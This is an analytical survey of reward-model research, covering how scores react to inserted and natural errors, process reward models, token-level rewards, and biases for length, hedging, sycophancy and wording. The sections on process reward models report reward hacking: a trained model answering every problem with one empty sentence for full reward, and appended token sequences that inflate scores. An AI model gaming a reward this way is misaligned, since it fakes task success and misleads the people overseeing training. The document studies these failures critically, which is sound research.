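A model may attend to something because of a decision it has already made. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint such as "I think the answer is B". At the point where the model answers, some heads, called readers, attend most strongly to the letter in the hint. The researchers warn that a head may do this simply because the model is about to choose that letter, so they base their causal claims on interventions.

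Other heads, the writers, usually attend most strongly to something else, yet patching them reverses many of the wrong answers. In one test, patching three readers and three writers undid about half of the switches to a wrong answer, and patching the writers alone undid almost as many. Someone relying on an attention map would wrongly conclude that only the readers matter.

Attention weights can still be part of the cause. Gupta and colleagues also compared versions of a model from before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which had made hints more influential. For the same prompt, they swapped the two versions' attention weights in six middle layers, ending about halfway up the network. For hints that suggest an answer, the swap moved the hint's influence 61 to 73 per cent of the way to the other version's level, in both a Llama-based model and an OLMo model. Swapping the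 weights in random sets of six layers, chosen to avoid the layers already known to matter, moved it by less than 30 per cent.

*From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) proposes a reward model that scores another model's attention and internal vectors. It argues that attention patterns are more than superficial correlations and can partly reveal the computation behind a model's behaviour. The experiments on consistency heads and middle-layer attention support this view, but in both, researchers used interventions to establish which heads or layers mattered. Neither experiment supports interpreting attention weights averaged over the last layer's heads.

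For a wrong year to lower a reward model's score, the network has to combine the year with the event it refers to. The result then has to reach the last token, and some component has to turn it into a change along w. A high attention weight from the last token to the year indicates only that information may have passed directly from the year to the last token. Whether that information changes the score depends on the preference data. If wrong dates rarely affected annotators' choices, the data provided little training signal for lowering the score when a date is wrong.

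## Whether scores fall for specific errors

Reward models often give a response a lower score when researchers insert a mistake into it. How reliably the score falls depends on the kind of mistake, its position in the response and the model's training data.

### Errors hidden in long responses

In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to repairing a single error. They had Gemini 2.5 answer 100 prompts at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. GPT-4o then wrote false statements to fit particular places in each answer. One copy of the answer contained the false statement, and the other had a similar true statement in the same place. A second set of pairs used a harmful phrase and a harmless counterpart.

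The number of insertions rose with length, at one per 1,000 tokens. Each insertion seems to have had its own pair, because 100 prompts, two kinds of error and 1 + 2 + … + 8 insertions multiply to exactly 7,200, the total number of pairs. An 8,000-token answer would then appear in eight pairs for each kind of error, with the error in a different place each time.

Huang and colleagues tested two models: a Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-4o acting as a judge. The Skywork model handled longer responses well, but its accuracy depended strongly on where the error was, and it was better at detecting errors towards the end. GPT-4o did best on responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and got worse as they grew longer. It also did worse on errors in the middle than at either end.

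The researchers suggest that the Skywork model attends mostly to the second half of its input. They argue that both inputs in a training pair begin with the same prompt, so the differences come later. They did not measure attention, and the argument is weak for such long responses because the prompt takes up only a small part of the input. A model could learn to neglect the prompt without neglecting the first few thousand tokens of the response.

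One-way attention is another possible explanation. When a false statement comes near the end, the model can compare it, at the statement's own position, with thousands of earlier tokens that may contradict it. Only the prompt comes before a false statement near the beginning, so the model can detect any contradiction with later text only at later positions. To separate the two explanations, one could keep the text before the error fixed and vary only the amount of unrelated text after it.

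Accuracy also records only which copy scored higher, so a penalty of 0.01 counts as much as a penalty of 2.0. If a model is right in 80 per cent of pairs, its average penalty could be large or tiny. A model that ignored facts would still be right about half the time.

The same benchmark's maths section includes mistakes that nobody deliberately inserted. Each pair contains a correct solution and an incorrect one, both averaging around 6,000 tokens. The 16 reward models among the top performers chose the correct solution 65 to 79 per cent of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, reached 90 per cent. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to written reasoning, which lets a general-purpose model work through the problem before choosing.

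But Gemini also saw both solutions side by side. When it scored each solution separately, as a reward model has to, its accuracy fell to 65 per cent. Some of that fall occurred because Gemini often gave both solutions the same score and the researchers counted ties as mistakes. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the advantage came from reasoning.

### Natural and induced factual errors

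Errors that an experimenter inserts may be easier to detect than those a language model makes on its own. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds. The benchmark gives a reward model four responses to each prompt, only one of which is good, and counts a success if the good one gets the highest score, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time.

For the section on factual accuracy, the researchers collected ordinary answers from several language models, along with answers from the same models when told to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each group of four, and the researchers dropped the roughly 30 per cent of groups where the two judges disagreed.

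Reward models performed worst when all the inaccurate answers were natural ones. Malik and colleagues take this as a sign that reward models are good at detecting induced errors. That may be true, but the induced errors could also be more obvious or change the wording in detectable ways. One inaccurate answer in the benchmark, about the rules of cricket, mentions a "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes. A reward model could give this answer a lower score because the phrase is strange, even if the model encodes nothing about cricket.

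Labelling mistakes could produce the same result. When a model has been told to make mistakes, that instruction is evidence, in addition to the judges' verdict, that its answer contains one. The label for a natural answer depends only on the judges. If they sometimes mark correct answers as incorrect, reward models will appear to do worse on natural errors even if they are equally sensitive to both kinds.

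Experiments with inserted errors probably overstate how well reward models detect natural errors. The final benchmark mixes inserted and natural errors, so its figures for factual errors are probably higher than they would be with natural errors alone.

Other sections of the benchmark contain different faults. The table shows how often three reward models gave the good response the highest score. The first is the Skywork model from Nadaf's experiments, the second is its successor, and the third is a larger model that Malik's team trained at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

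| Fault in the three bad responses | Skywork, 8B (%) | Skywork V2, 8B (%) | Ai2, 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a different question | 96.2 | 98.4 | 86.5 |
| Complies where it should refuse | 93.3 | 96.7 | 88.4 |
| Contains factual errors | 69.9 | 84.6 | 81.3 |
| Gets the maths wrong | 62.8 | 77.6 | 69.9 |
| Breaks a precise instruction | 42.5 | 66.3 | 41.9 |

All three models do best on faults that affect the whole response. A refusal reads differently from instructions for building a tattoo gun, and an answer to the wrong question is about a different subject throughout. A factual error or a calculation mistake may involve only a few words.

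The precise instructions are constraints such as avoiding the letter "u" or ending every sentence with an emoji. Comparisons on these instructions control best for other differences between responses, because the same language model writes all four responses to a prompt and a program checks whether each one obeys the constraint. With fewer other cues, two of the three reward models chose the right response less than half the time.

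Even the higher figures don't prove that a model detected the error. In the factual section, the four responses are separate pieces of writing that differ in length, detail and phrasing, so a model can rank them correctly based on those differences rather than the error.

### Corrupted reasoning in process reward models

Process reward models score each step of a solution, so they ought to be the most sensitive to individual mistakes. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) edited thousands of maths solutions and measured how the scores changed. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models, one from Skywork and one from Qwen, which both produce scores between 0 and 1. Skywork's model estimates the chance of success at each step, so the researchers used its score for the last step as the score for the whole solution. Qwen's model looks for the first mistake, so they used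 its lowest score for any step.

GPT-4o made some edits that changed only the wording and others that damaged the logic, for example by adding a false assumption to a step, which the researchers call a hallucination. The researchers also changed the numbers in the question but not the solution, swapped in an unrelated question, or removed the question. The table shows the average change in score.

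| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make it more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changing the numbers in the question is the clearest of these tests because the solution stays the same word for word, so an odd phrase or a change of style cannot explain the lower score. The drop must come from the mismatch between the solution and the question. With Qwen's model, the solution lost most of its score when the numbers conflicted but very little when the question was missing, as one would expect if the model responds to contradictions.

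The model reacted unevenly to false assumptions, with many solutions losing their entire score and others losing almost nothing. The average fall of 0.78 is roughly what would result if four in five solutions dropped from 1 to 0 and the rest kept their scores. Some of the solutions whose scores barely changed may have scored low from the start, since the researchers' original set includes solutions with mistakes.

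Skywork's weak reaction may be partly justified. In Tiwari and colleagues' example, the added text reads "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20". This unjustified assumption is a flaw, but the solution can still reach the right answer, and Skywork's model estimates the chance that it will. The difference between the models could also come partly from which step's score is used. Later steps can make up for a bad one if the last step's score is used, whereas one bad step can decide the result if the lowest score is used.

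The results for unrelated questions are unreliable. The researchers write that Skywork's scores typically fell by about 0.8 while Qwen's hardly changed, but this conflicts with the averages in their table. They also write in a caption that Qwen's model misses hallucinations, although its average score fell by 0.78.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that process reward models detect fluent writing more than they check reasoning, but the results for Qwen's model suggest the opposite. Rewording a solution barely affected its score, while changing the numbers in the question, which leaves the solution just as fluent, reduced the score almost to zero.

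Their training experiments support the conclusion better. They used a smaller Skywork model to train a language model on problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4 per cent. On new problems, training raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, but rephrasing the solutions without changing the mathematics lowered it to 0.472. About 43 per cent of the gain therefore depended on wording. A reward model can be insensitive to rewording in ordinary solutions and still favour certain phrases enough for a language model to learn to exploit them during training.

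Adding a hundred tokens had an even larger effect on the small Skywork model. The researchers searched for tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions, and found sequences made mostly of formatting marks and connecting words such as "Therefore". Appending these sequences to solutions that the search had not used raised the average score from 0.305 to 0.924. The same attack had little effect on the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model and failed against Qwen's model. Each test used only eight solutions.

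Qwen's reward model failed differently when it was used to train a language model. The language model learned to answer every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which solves nothing but received a reward of 1.0. The sentence contains no mistake, so a reward model that only penalises mistakes would not lower its score.

### Rewards that fall at the error

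Some models produce a reward at every token, so we can see whether the reward falls at the mistake. The strongest results come from the test on corrupted school maths problems mentioned earlier, in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Each solution had one number or operator changed in the working but kept the correct final answer. The table shows how often the largest drop in reward was close to the change, for reward models built on three different base models.

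| Base model | Within 1 token (%) | Chance (%) | Within 7 tokens (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.6 | 11.4 | 54.9 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8 | 12.1 | 80.6 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 62.0 | 11.7 | 70.3 | 31.8 |

The results for drops within one token of the error are the most convincing. With the Llama model, the largest drop in score was that close in about two-thirds of solutions, more than five times the chance rate. With a version that produced a reward only every 15 tokens, the largest drop was within seven tokens of the error in 86.1 per cent of solutions. This was the highest figure in the study, but chance alone would give 56 per cent.

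These models learned to locate errors without labels for individual steps. Their positive examples were expert solutions and model-written solutions that reached the expert's answer. Their negative examples were solutions that reached a different answer and expert solutions with errors inserted. An expert solution and its corrupted copy are identical up to the error, so a model can't tell them apart before that point. It can only lower the reward once the error appears, which probably explains much of the result.

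The models were both trained and tested on artificially corrupted solutions, which limits what the result means. For natural mistakes, the researchers give examples but no hit rates. In one example, the reward drops at the step "12 - 2/3(12) = 4", which is correct as arithmetic, so the mistake must be in how the step applies to the problem. If the model regularly detects such mistakes, it does more than check arithmetic, but a few examples aren't enough to establish that.

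A reward that locates errors may still work poorly for training. A Qwen2.5 model trained with the reward at every token solved 38.4 per cent of the school maths problems, compared with 85.8 per cent when the reward came only at the end. The researchers attribute the difference to noise, because rewarding every token passes on more of the reward model's mistakes.

In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, Han, Hu and Liu (2026) obtained a weaker form of localisation from whole-response labels. The language model they studied starts with random vectors for all positions, refines them together over many steps and converts them into tokens at the end, instead of writing one token after another. A second network, the critic, takes the unfinished vectors and predicts separately at each position whether a program will accept the final answer. Every position is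 trained on the same target, which is whether the whole answer was right.

On failed sudoku solutions, the cell with the critic's lowest prediction was wrong in 62 to 65 per cent of cases, depending on the stage of the refinement, compared with 42 per cent for a random cell. In a second test, Han and colleagues changed one token in a correct solution and looked for the position where the prediction fell most.

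| Task | Largest fall at the changed token (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 11–22 | 1.2 |
| Logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers | 23–30 | 6.5 |
| Reach a target number by arithmetic | 8–61 | 3.7 |
| Reach 24 from four numbers | 13–26 | 5.6 |

The critic locates errors better than chance on every task, but in most cases its prediction falls most somewhere other than the error. Most of the variation in its predictions reflects whether the whole answer is right. Within a failed sudoku, the critic gave a wrong cell a lower prediction than a correct one only 56 to 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

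Han and colleagues therefore claim only that their critic is sensitive to position, not that its predictions can be read as credit for each token. They also point out that one wrong cell is enough to make a sudoku fail, but one correct cell doesn't make it succeed, which helps to explain the difference.

Locating an error and penalising it are also separate abilities. The researchers compared this critic, which makes separate predictions, with one that makes a single prediction from the average of all positions. When they changed a token to make a game of 24 answer wrong, the predicted log-odds of success fell by 2.04 with separate predictions and by 1.76 with a single one. A fall of 2.04 would lower a predicted 95 per cent chance of success to about 71 per cent. That is a small fall for an error that made the answer wrong, though the critic was scoring an unfinished answer that later steps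 might still have repaired.

Both studies trained their models with a loss at many positions, on problems with checkable answers. Nikulkov's standard reward model, which had a loss only at the last token, showed no clear reaction at the wrong Fibonacci number. So language models can learn to lower a reward at the error, but ordinary preference training does little to teach them this. A standard model may still penalise the error in its final score.

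### How preference data changes the penalties

Whether a reward model penalises a specific error depends heavily on its preference data. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from five base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using two collections of preference pairs. With the Tulu collection, the best models chose the factually accurate response 69 to 75 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 63 per cent with the Skywork collection. With Skywork, they were better at rejecting responses that answered the wrong question, doing so 83 to 94 per cent of the time, compared with 71 to 76 per cent with Tulu.

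Tulu's larger size (270,000 pairs, against Skywork's 80,000) might explain its advantage on facts, but it can't explain Skywork's advantage on relevance. The same network can penalise factual errors or irrelevance more heavily, depending on the comparisons it is trained on. Training on both collections gave the Llama-based model 74.3 per cent on facts and 90.7 per cent on relevance, each close to the better result from training on one collection.

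Ordinary reward models penalise harmful or irrelevant responses fairly reliably, factual errors less reliably, and wrong calculations or failures to follow instructions least reliably. Their penalties for factual errors are probably less reliable when the error is a natural one and, in the Skywork model, also when it comes early in a long response. Process reward models can penalise a single conflicting number severely, but the two that Tiwari's team tested reacted very differently to the same false assumptions. We therefore can't infer that a model sensitive to one kind of error will penalise another.

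## Broad patterns that reward scores follow

Besides penalising errors, reward models respond to properties of a whole response, such as its length, its tone and how confident it sounds. An answer with the wrong year for the Moon landing may still outscore a correct one if it does better on these properties. To measure how much a property affects scores, researchers have to separate it from whatever tends to occur with it.

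### Four ways to isolate a pattern

Comparing the average scores of long and short responses does not isolate a preference for length, because long responses may also be more accurate or better organised. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o to rewrite each response to try to change only one attribute, but GPT-4o also changes things it was not asked to change, such as typos.

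They tested this on film reviews, adding typos to the reviews that began with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, the score rose to −5.6, as if the vowel had cost 2.0 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so the typos had caused the whole difference. RATE therefore ignores the original and compares the first rewrite with the second:

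effect of an attribute = average of [r(rewrite with the attribute) − r(rewrite without it)]

GPT-4o has edited both versions, so the side effects of its edits cancel out if they are the same in both directions and add to the score independently of the attribute. The first condition is doubtful for length, because lengthening a text means inventing content and shortening it means dropping some.

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, explain a reward model's preferences one comparison at a time. They use 15 attributes, including correctness, verbosity and appropriateness. For each attribute, GPT-4o lists the relevant words in a response and then rewrites the text around them, making the preferred response worse or the other one better. If the reward model's preference flips, the method counts the attribute as relevant. In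 comparisons about harmlessness, it found at least one flip for each of the two responses 69 per cent of the time, against 22 per cent for random rewrites. How often an attribute flips preferences depends partly on how close the two scores were to begin with. The method also has no second rewrite to cancel the side effects of the first, so those effects remain.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, scored single tokens instead of rewritten responses. For ten reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, they scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 models and 256,000 for Gemma models. The search is complete, but one-word answers are unlike most of the responses in preference data.

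Sparse autoencoders look for patterns inside the network. An autoencoder of this kind learns to express a hidden vector as a sum of a few features from a very large set:

h ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

Each f is the fixed direction of a feature, and each a is the strength of that feature in a given text. Most of the a's are zero. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts in which it is strong. They then set its strength to zero, run the rest of the network and measure how the score changes. Unlike an attention weight, a feature therefore has a rough meaning and a signed effect on the score.

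### Length

Fein and colleagues tested the effect of length using school maths problems, where a solution can get longer without becoming more or less correct. Each problem had a correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one of similar length (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). The table shows how often five reward models preferred the correct solution to the incorrect one. The last column uses a correction described below.

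| Reward model | Normal length (%) | Padded (%) | Padded, after correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, an older model | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| Ai2, Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

The DeBERTa model could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but it chose the correct solution 84 per cent of the time when that solution was much longer. The four newer models favour shorter solutions. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected. A small Llama model wrote the padding, and if it introduced mistakes, some of the penalty for longer solutions may be legitimate.

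On RewardBench 2, however, the same four models tended to score longer responses higher, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. These results are compatible if the longer responses in that benchmark are also better in other ways, or if the models treat length differently outside maths. Results from RATE point towards the first explanation. In several leading reward models, Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length than a comparison of averages gave, and they suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. They also used RATE to compare a reward model with a successor designed to be less biased. They found that the successor had improved less on length than it seemed to, and that it may have begun to penalise complexity.

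### Biases that a linear correction removes

Fein and colleagues' correction treats a bias as a direction in the final hidden state. For length, they average the last token's final vector over padded solutions, subtract the average over normal ones, and scale the result to length 1. Calling this direction p, they remove it from every new response:

corrected h = h − (p·h)p

The score then changes by −(p·h)(w·p), so the correction has an effect only if p is not at right angles to w.

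The correction works best on the bias against hedging. Before it was applied, a hedge in front of a correct answer lowered accuracy by 9 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. Afterwards, the change was less than 4 points in every model, and in two of them accuracy was slightly higher with the hedge.

The correction comes after the last layer, so it doesn't change any attention weights. A model that penalises hedges heavily and a corrected version that barely penalises them will produce identical attention heat maps for any response.

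Position bias is harder to remove. Fein and colleagues moved the correct answer to a multiple-choice question between options A and D and measured how much accuracy varied. On maths questions, the standard deviation across positions was 27.7 points for DeBERTa, and the correction cut it to 4.3. It fell only from 17.2 to 16.0 for the smallest Skywork model and did not fall for the Llama-based one.

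The correction did not work for sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user. The researchers took questions that each reward model could judge correctly and added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The models preferred the wrong answer between 24 and 63 per cent of the time. Removing the direction for agreement had mixed effects. On maths questions, it raised the rate at which the Ai2 model accepted a wrong suggestion from 76 to 89 per cent. On questions this model had got wrong, the rate at which it accepted a correct suggestion fell from 96 to 28 per cent. Agreement is hard to separate from quality because agreeing with a user who is right is part of a good answer.

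The researchers also tested whether responses in the style of particular language models scored higher. They compared how probable a response was under one language model with its median probability under nine others, and correlated the difference with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, which corresponds to roughly 1 per cent of the variation in the ranking of scores. For some language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, or 4 to 16 per cent.

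Correcting for length, hedging and position all at once lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. If the models had ranked responses mainly by these three properties, accuracy should have fallen much more. However, a single direction may not capture everything a model encodes about length, so some of the bias may remain.

### Changes of wording and format

In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested 26 reward models by altering text in ten ways. Five changes affected the prompt, such as typos or a stray web link. The other five affected the responses: synonyms, added length, Markdown formatting, translation, and translation combined with formatting. For each pair of responses, they measured the model's confidence in the preferred one (its Bradley-Terry probability) before and after the change. The effect size is the average drop in confidence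 divided by the standard deviation of the drops.

On general chat questions, 66 of the 130 tests on responses showed a statistically significant drop, compared with 41 of the 130 on prompts. Zang and colleagues conclude that style changes are the greater risk, and that reward models may rely on matching words rather than understanding meaning.

Synonyms and translation account for 42 of those 66 drops. Without them, changes to responses lowered confidence in 31 per cent of tests, about the same as changes to prompts (32 per cent). Added length caused a significant drop in only 4 of the 26 models. This is not evidence against a length bias, because the test changes both responses in a pair, and a bonus that both receive cancels out.

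It is also unclear how much of the synonym effect is a fault. Replacing words with near-equivalents can make a response less precise, and a model that detects this should become less confident. *Reward Auditor* calls these changes semantically equivalent but elsewhere describes them as altering the response's "semantic core". The models were much more stable on maths and code, which would be surprising if they only matched words.

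Single-word answers give a cleaner test of wording. Christian and colleagues report that reward models overvalue common words. More frequent words scored significantly higher in all ten models when the question asked for the best thing ever, in eight when it asked for the greatest, and in seven when it asked for the worst. But positive words are also more common in English. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the effect appeared in two models for the best, five for the greatest and eight for the worst. For the two positive questions, much of the apparent preference for common words was a preference for positive words, which are better answers to those questions.

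The models scored positive words higher when the question asked for the "best" and negative words higher when it asked for the "worst", so they do not simply apply a fixed list of good and bad words.

Some words nevertheless scored badly whatever the question. When a Llama-based model with 3 billion parameters scored answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, "homosexuals" received the second-lowest score in the entire vocabulary, below nearly every fragment of program code. In a Gemma-based model, a search for low-scoring short answers turned up "Jews" for both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. Christian and colleagues suspect that names of minority groups appear disproportionately in the rejected responses of data collected to teach models to be harmless. A model that has learned this association would lower the score of a harmless sentence because of one word, and an attention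 map might well highlight that word even though it isn't an error.

Reward models also differ a good deal in what they respond to. The researchers had each model score thousands of things and concepts that internet users had ranked. Five models scored "Unconditional love" highest, while ArmoRM's top choice was the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach". On average, the models' rankings agreed moderately with one another (Kendall's tau of 0.55) and less with the human ranking (0.29).

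Training data explain some of these differences. Jiang and colleagues studied two reward models with the same DeBERTa architecture, only one of which had trained on the harmlessness comparisons used in the test. They made the preferred response worse along each attribute, then ranked the attributes by how often this flipped each model's preference. The two rankings were almost unrelated (a tau of 0.16). The model trained on the harmlessness comparisons reacted most to changes in harmlessness and related attributes.

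Many of the preferred responses in these comparisons avoid a harmful request by asking something like "What do you mean?", and GPT-4o often made them less polite by inserting just "the hell". Jiang and colleagues had not planned this edit, but they collected 110 such pairs and recorded how often each reward model scored the rude version higher.

| Reward model | Preferred the rude version (%) |
|---|---|
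| Pythia, 1.4B | 75 |
| DeBERTa, first version | 51 |
| DeBERTa, second version | 56 |
| OffsetBias, Llama 8B | 30 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 15 |

The Skywork model scored a response with two rude words lower than an otherwise identical response without them in 85 per cent of cases. The smaller models lack this specific reaction to rudeness.

### Features that raise or lower the score

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* looks for such reactions inside a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, built on GPT-J and trained on HH-RLHF. The project trained autoencoders with 32,000 features each on six layers. It used gradients to estimate each feature's effect on the score, then removed the 300 most promising features one at a time to measure their actual effect.

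Features for web addresses, "I don't know" and repeated text lowered the score. Others raised it, including one for "No problem" after a "Thank you" and several for telling the user "You're right". These effects could be large. In one response, removing the "I don't know" feature raised the score from 4.79 to 6.02. Adding a thank-you exchange to a correct answer about the capital of France also raised the score, although the exchange added nothing to the answer.

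The features explain only part of the score gaps. In one example, removing the repetition features closed most, but not all, of the gap between repetitive and ordinary answers. For web addresses, removing the five most influential features together still left a gap. The project examined only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences, and it gives no overall figure for how much of the reward the named features explain.

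A reader of the study traced two of these patterns to the labels. In the HH-RLHF training data, "https://" appears only in the rejected response in 940 pairs and only in the preferred one in 199. Always scoring the response with the link lower would therefore be right for 83 per cent of these pairs. With no other information about the pairs, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a score difference of ln(940/199) = 1.55. For "I don't know", the counts are 230 and 165, which give a difference of only 0.33.

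More recent methods build features into the reward model or use them to examine its training data. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) inserts an autoencoder into the network so that a score can be traced to a few features. *SparseRM* (2025) trains a single-layer reward head on directions that an autoencoder links to preferences. *SAFER* (2025) identifies safety-related features inside a reward model and tests them by corrupting or cleaning its preference data.

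### Why broad patterns survive noisy labels

Unreliable labels give broad patterns an advantage in training. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of chatbot responses from HH-RLHF. Their choices matched the dataset's labels only 56 per cent of the time. In 200 cases, Wu then showed them the response they had rejected, as if they had chosen it, and asked them to justify their choice. They missed the swap in 91 per cent of cases. One participant picked a reasonable answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then, after the swap, praised the accuracy of the other answer, which describes Lucifer as a planet.

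Wu also trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping some labels. With 30 per cent swapped, a small DeBERTa model still chose the preferred response more than 61 per cent of the time, only 4.5 percentage points less than with the original labels. The average difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster. It halved when about 16 per cent of labels were swapped for DeBERTa, and 33 per cent for a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters.

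It is tempting to conclude that a model which tolerates so many wrong labels can have learned only something crude. But this tolerance follows from the arithmetic of random swaps. If a share p of the original labels favours one kind of response, and a share s of all labels is swapped, the share that still favours it is

0.5 + (1 − 2s)(p − 0.5)

As long as s is below one half, this value stays on the same side of 0.5 as p. With p = 0.8 and s = 0.3, it is 0.62. A model that fits the labels perfectly would still rank the responses correctly, but the difference between their scores would fall from 1.39 to 0.49. This applies to both a penalty for wrong dates and a preference for long answers.

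The difference comes from how many examples the model has of each pattern. Suppose only ten training pairs involve a certain error, and annotators prefer the correct version 80 per cent of the time. The chance that most of the ten labels favour the error is below 1 per cent with the original labels and 13 per cent after swapping 30 per cent of them. With a thousand pairs, the chance is negligible in both cases. Nearly every pair of responses differs in length, but very few differ in the year they give for the Moon landing. Noise should therefore weaken penalties for rare errors first, unless the model learns to treat many different errors as instances of one fault.

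The size of the score difference also matters. Swapping the 30 per cent of pairs with the narrowest differences almost eliminated the signal, while swapping the 30 per cent with the widest left most of it. Two answers that differ by a single error would probably be among the pairs with narrow differences.

Wu argues that noisy labels make reward models rely more on length. The correlation between length and reward supports this, rising from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30 per cent swapped. Wu's headline figure, a rise to 0.39 with 50 per cent swapped, does not support the argument, because it compares an ordinary correlation (0.16) with a rank correlation (0.39). The ordinary correlation at 50 per cent was 0.15. At that level the labels contain no information about preferences, so any link with length must come from the pretrained network or from chance.

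### Patterns and penalties in the same score

A bias towards broad patterns can decide which answer ranks higher without weakening the penalty for an error, so this evidence does not show that reward models match patterns instead of detecting defects. For example, a reward model might add 0.002 for every word and subtract 0.8 for the wrong landing year. A 700-word answer with the wrong year would then score the same as a 300-word answer with the right one, and a longer answer with the mistake would score higher. Correcting the year without changing the length would still always raise the score by 0.8.

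Real models show signs of both. The four newer models in Fein and colleagues' maths test preferred the correct solution 75 to 85 per cent of the time when the solutions were similar in length. The misspelt film review lost 2.0 points for its typos, and some process reward models lower a score sharply when one number conflicts with the question. But Dou and colleagues' reward model made little use of the earlier turns of a conversation, so it can hardly have checked responses against them.

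A feature's share of the variance in scores depends on how common it is as well as how much it changes the score, so comparing shares does not show which feature has the larger effect on a response either. A feature that appears in a share q of responses and changes the score by d accounts for a variance of d² × q(1 − q), if it is unrelated to everything else that affects the score. Suppose that 1 per cent of responses contain a wrong date, that each loses 0.8, and that scores have a standard deviation of 2. Wrong dates then account for 0.0063 of a total variance of 4, or 0.16 per cent, even though the model penalises them every time. The same reasoning applies to the 1 per cent that Fein and colleagues report for model style. A feature with a small share can also become important in training, because a language model can learn to put a favoured pattern into every response.

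The features found by autoencoders also complicate the distinction, because a penalty can be narrow without depending on whether the text is wrong. A penalty for web addresses, for example, falls on particular characters such as the "://" after "https", but it applies to useful links as well as invented ones. An attention map that highlighted a false link would therefore mislead in the same way as the map of the imaginary model that rewards any exact date.

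### Why a broad pattern leaves no peak

Web addresses, hedges and rude words take up only a few tokens, so a heat map could in principle show them, but length and tone are spread over the whole response. In the imaginary model above, a 700-word answer gains 1.4 from its length and loses 0.8 from its wrong year. Even a perfect map of contributions would show +0.002 at each word and −0.8 at the year. The value at the year would be 400 times the size of the value at any other word, although length has the larger total effect.

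Length is even harder to see in an attention map. A head takes a weighted average, and the average of 700 identical vectors is the same as the average of 300, so a head cannot measure length just by attending to every word. It could do so using an attention sink, such as the start token. Suppose that each word is one token and that, before the softmax divides by the total, the start token has a value of 1,000 and every word has a value of 1. The words together then receive 300/1,300, or 23 per cent, of the attention in a 300-word response, and 700/1,700, or 41 per cent, in a 700-word response. If the sink adds nothing to the head's output, that output is 1.8 times as large for the longer response.

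Meanwhile, each word's weight falls from 0.00077 to 0.00059. As the response grows, the head adds more to the score even though every word looks fainter on the attention map.

A broad pattern can still produce a peak in attention if earlier layers have gathered information about it at one position, as happens in some language models with sentiment at a full stop. The peak would then fall on a punctuation mark, and the words that set the tone of the response could all receive little attention.
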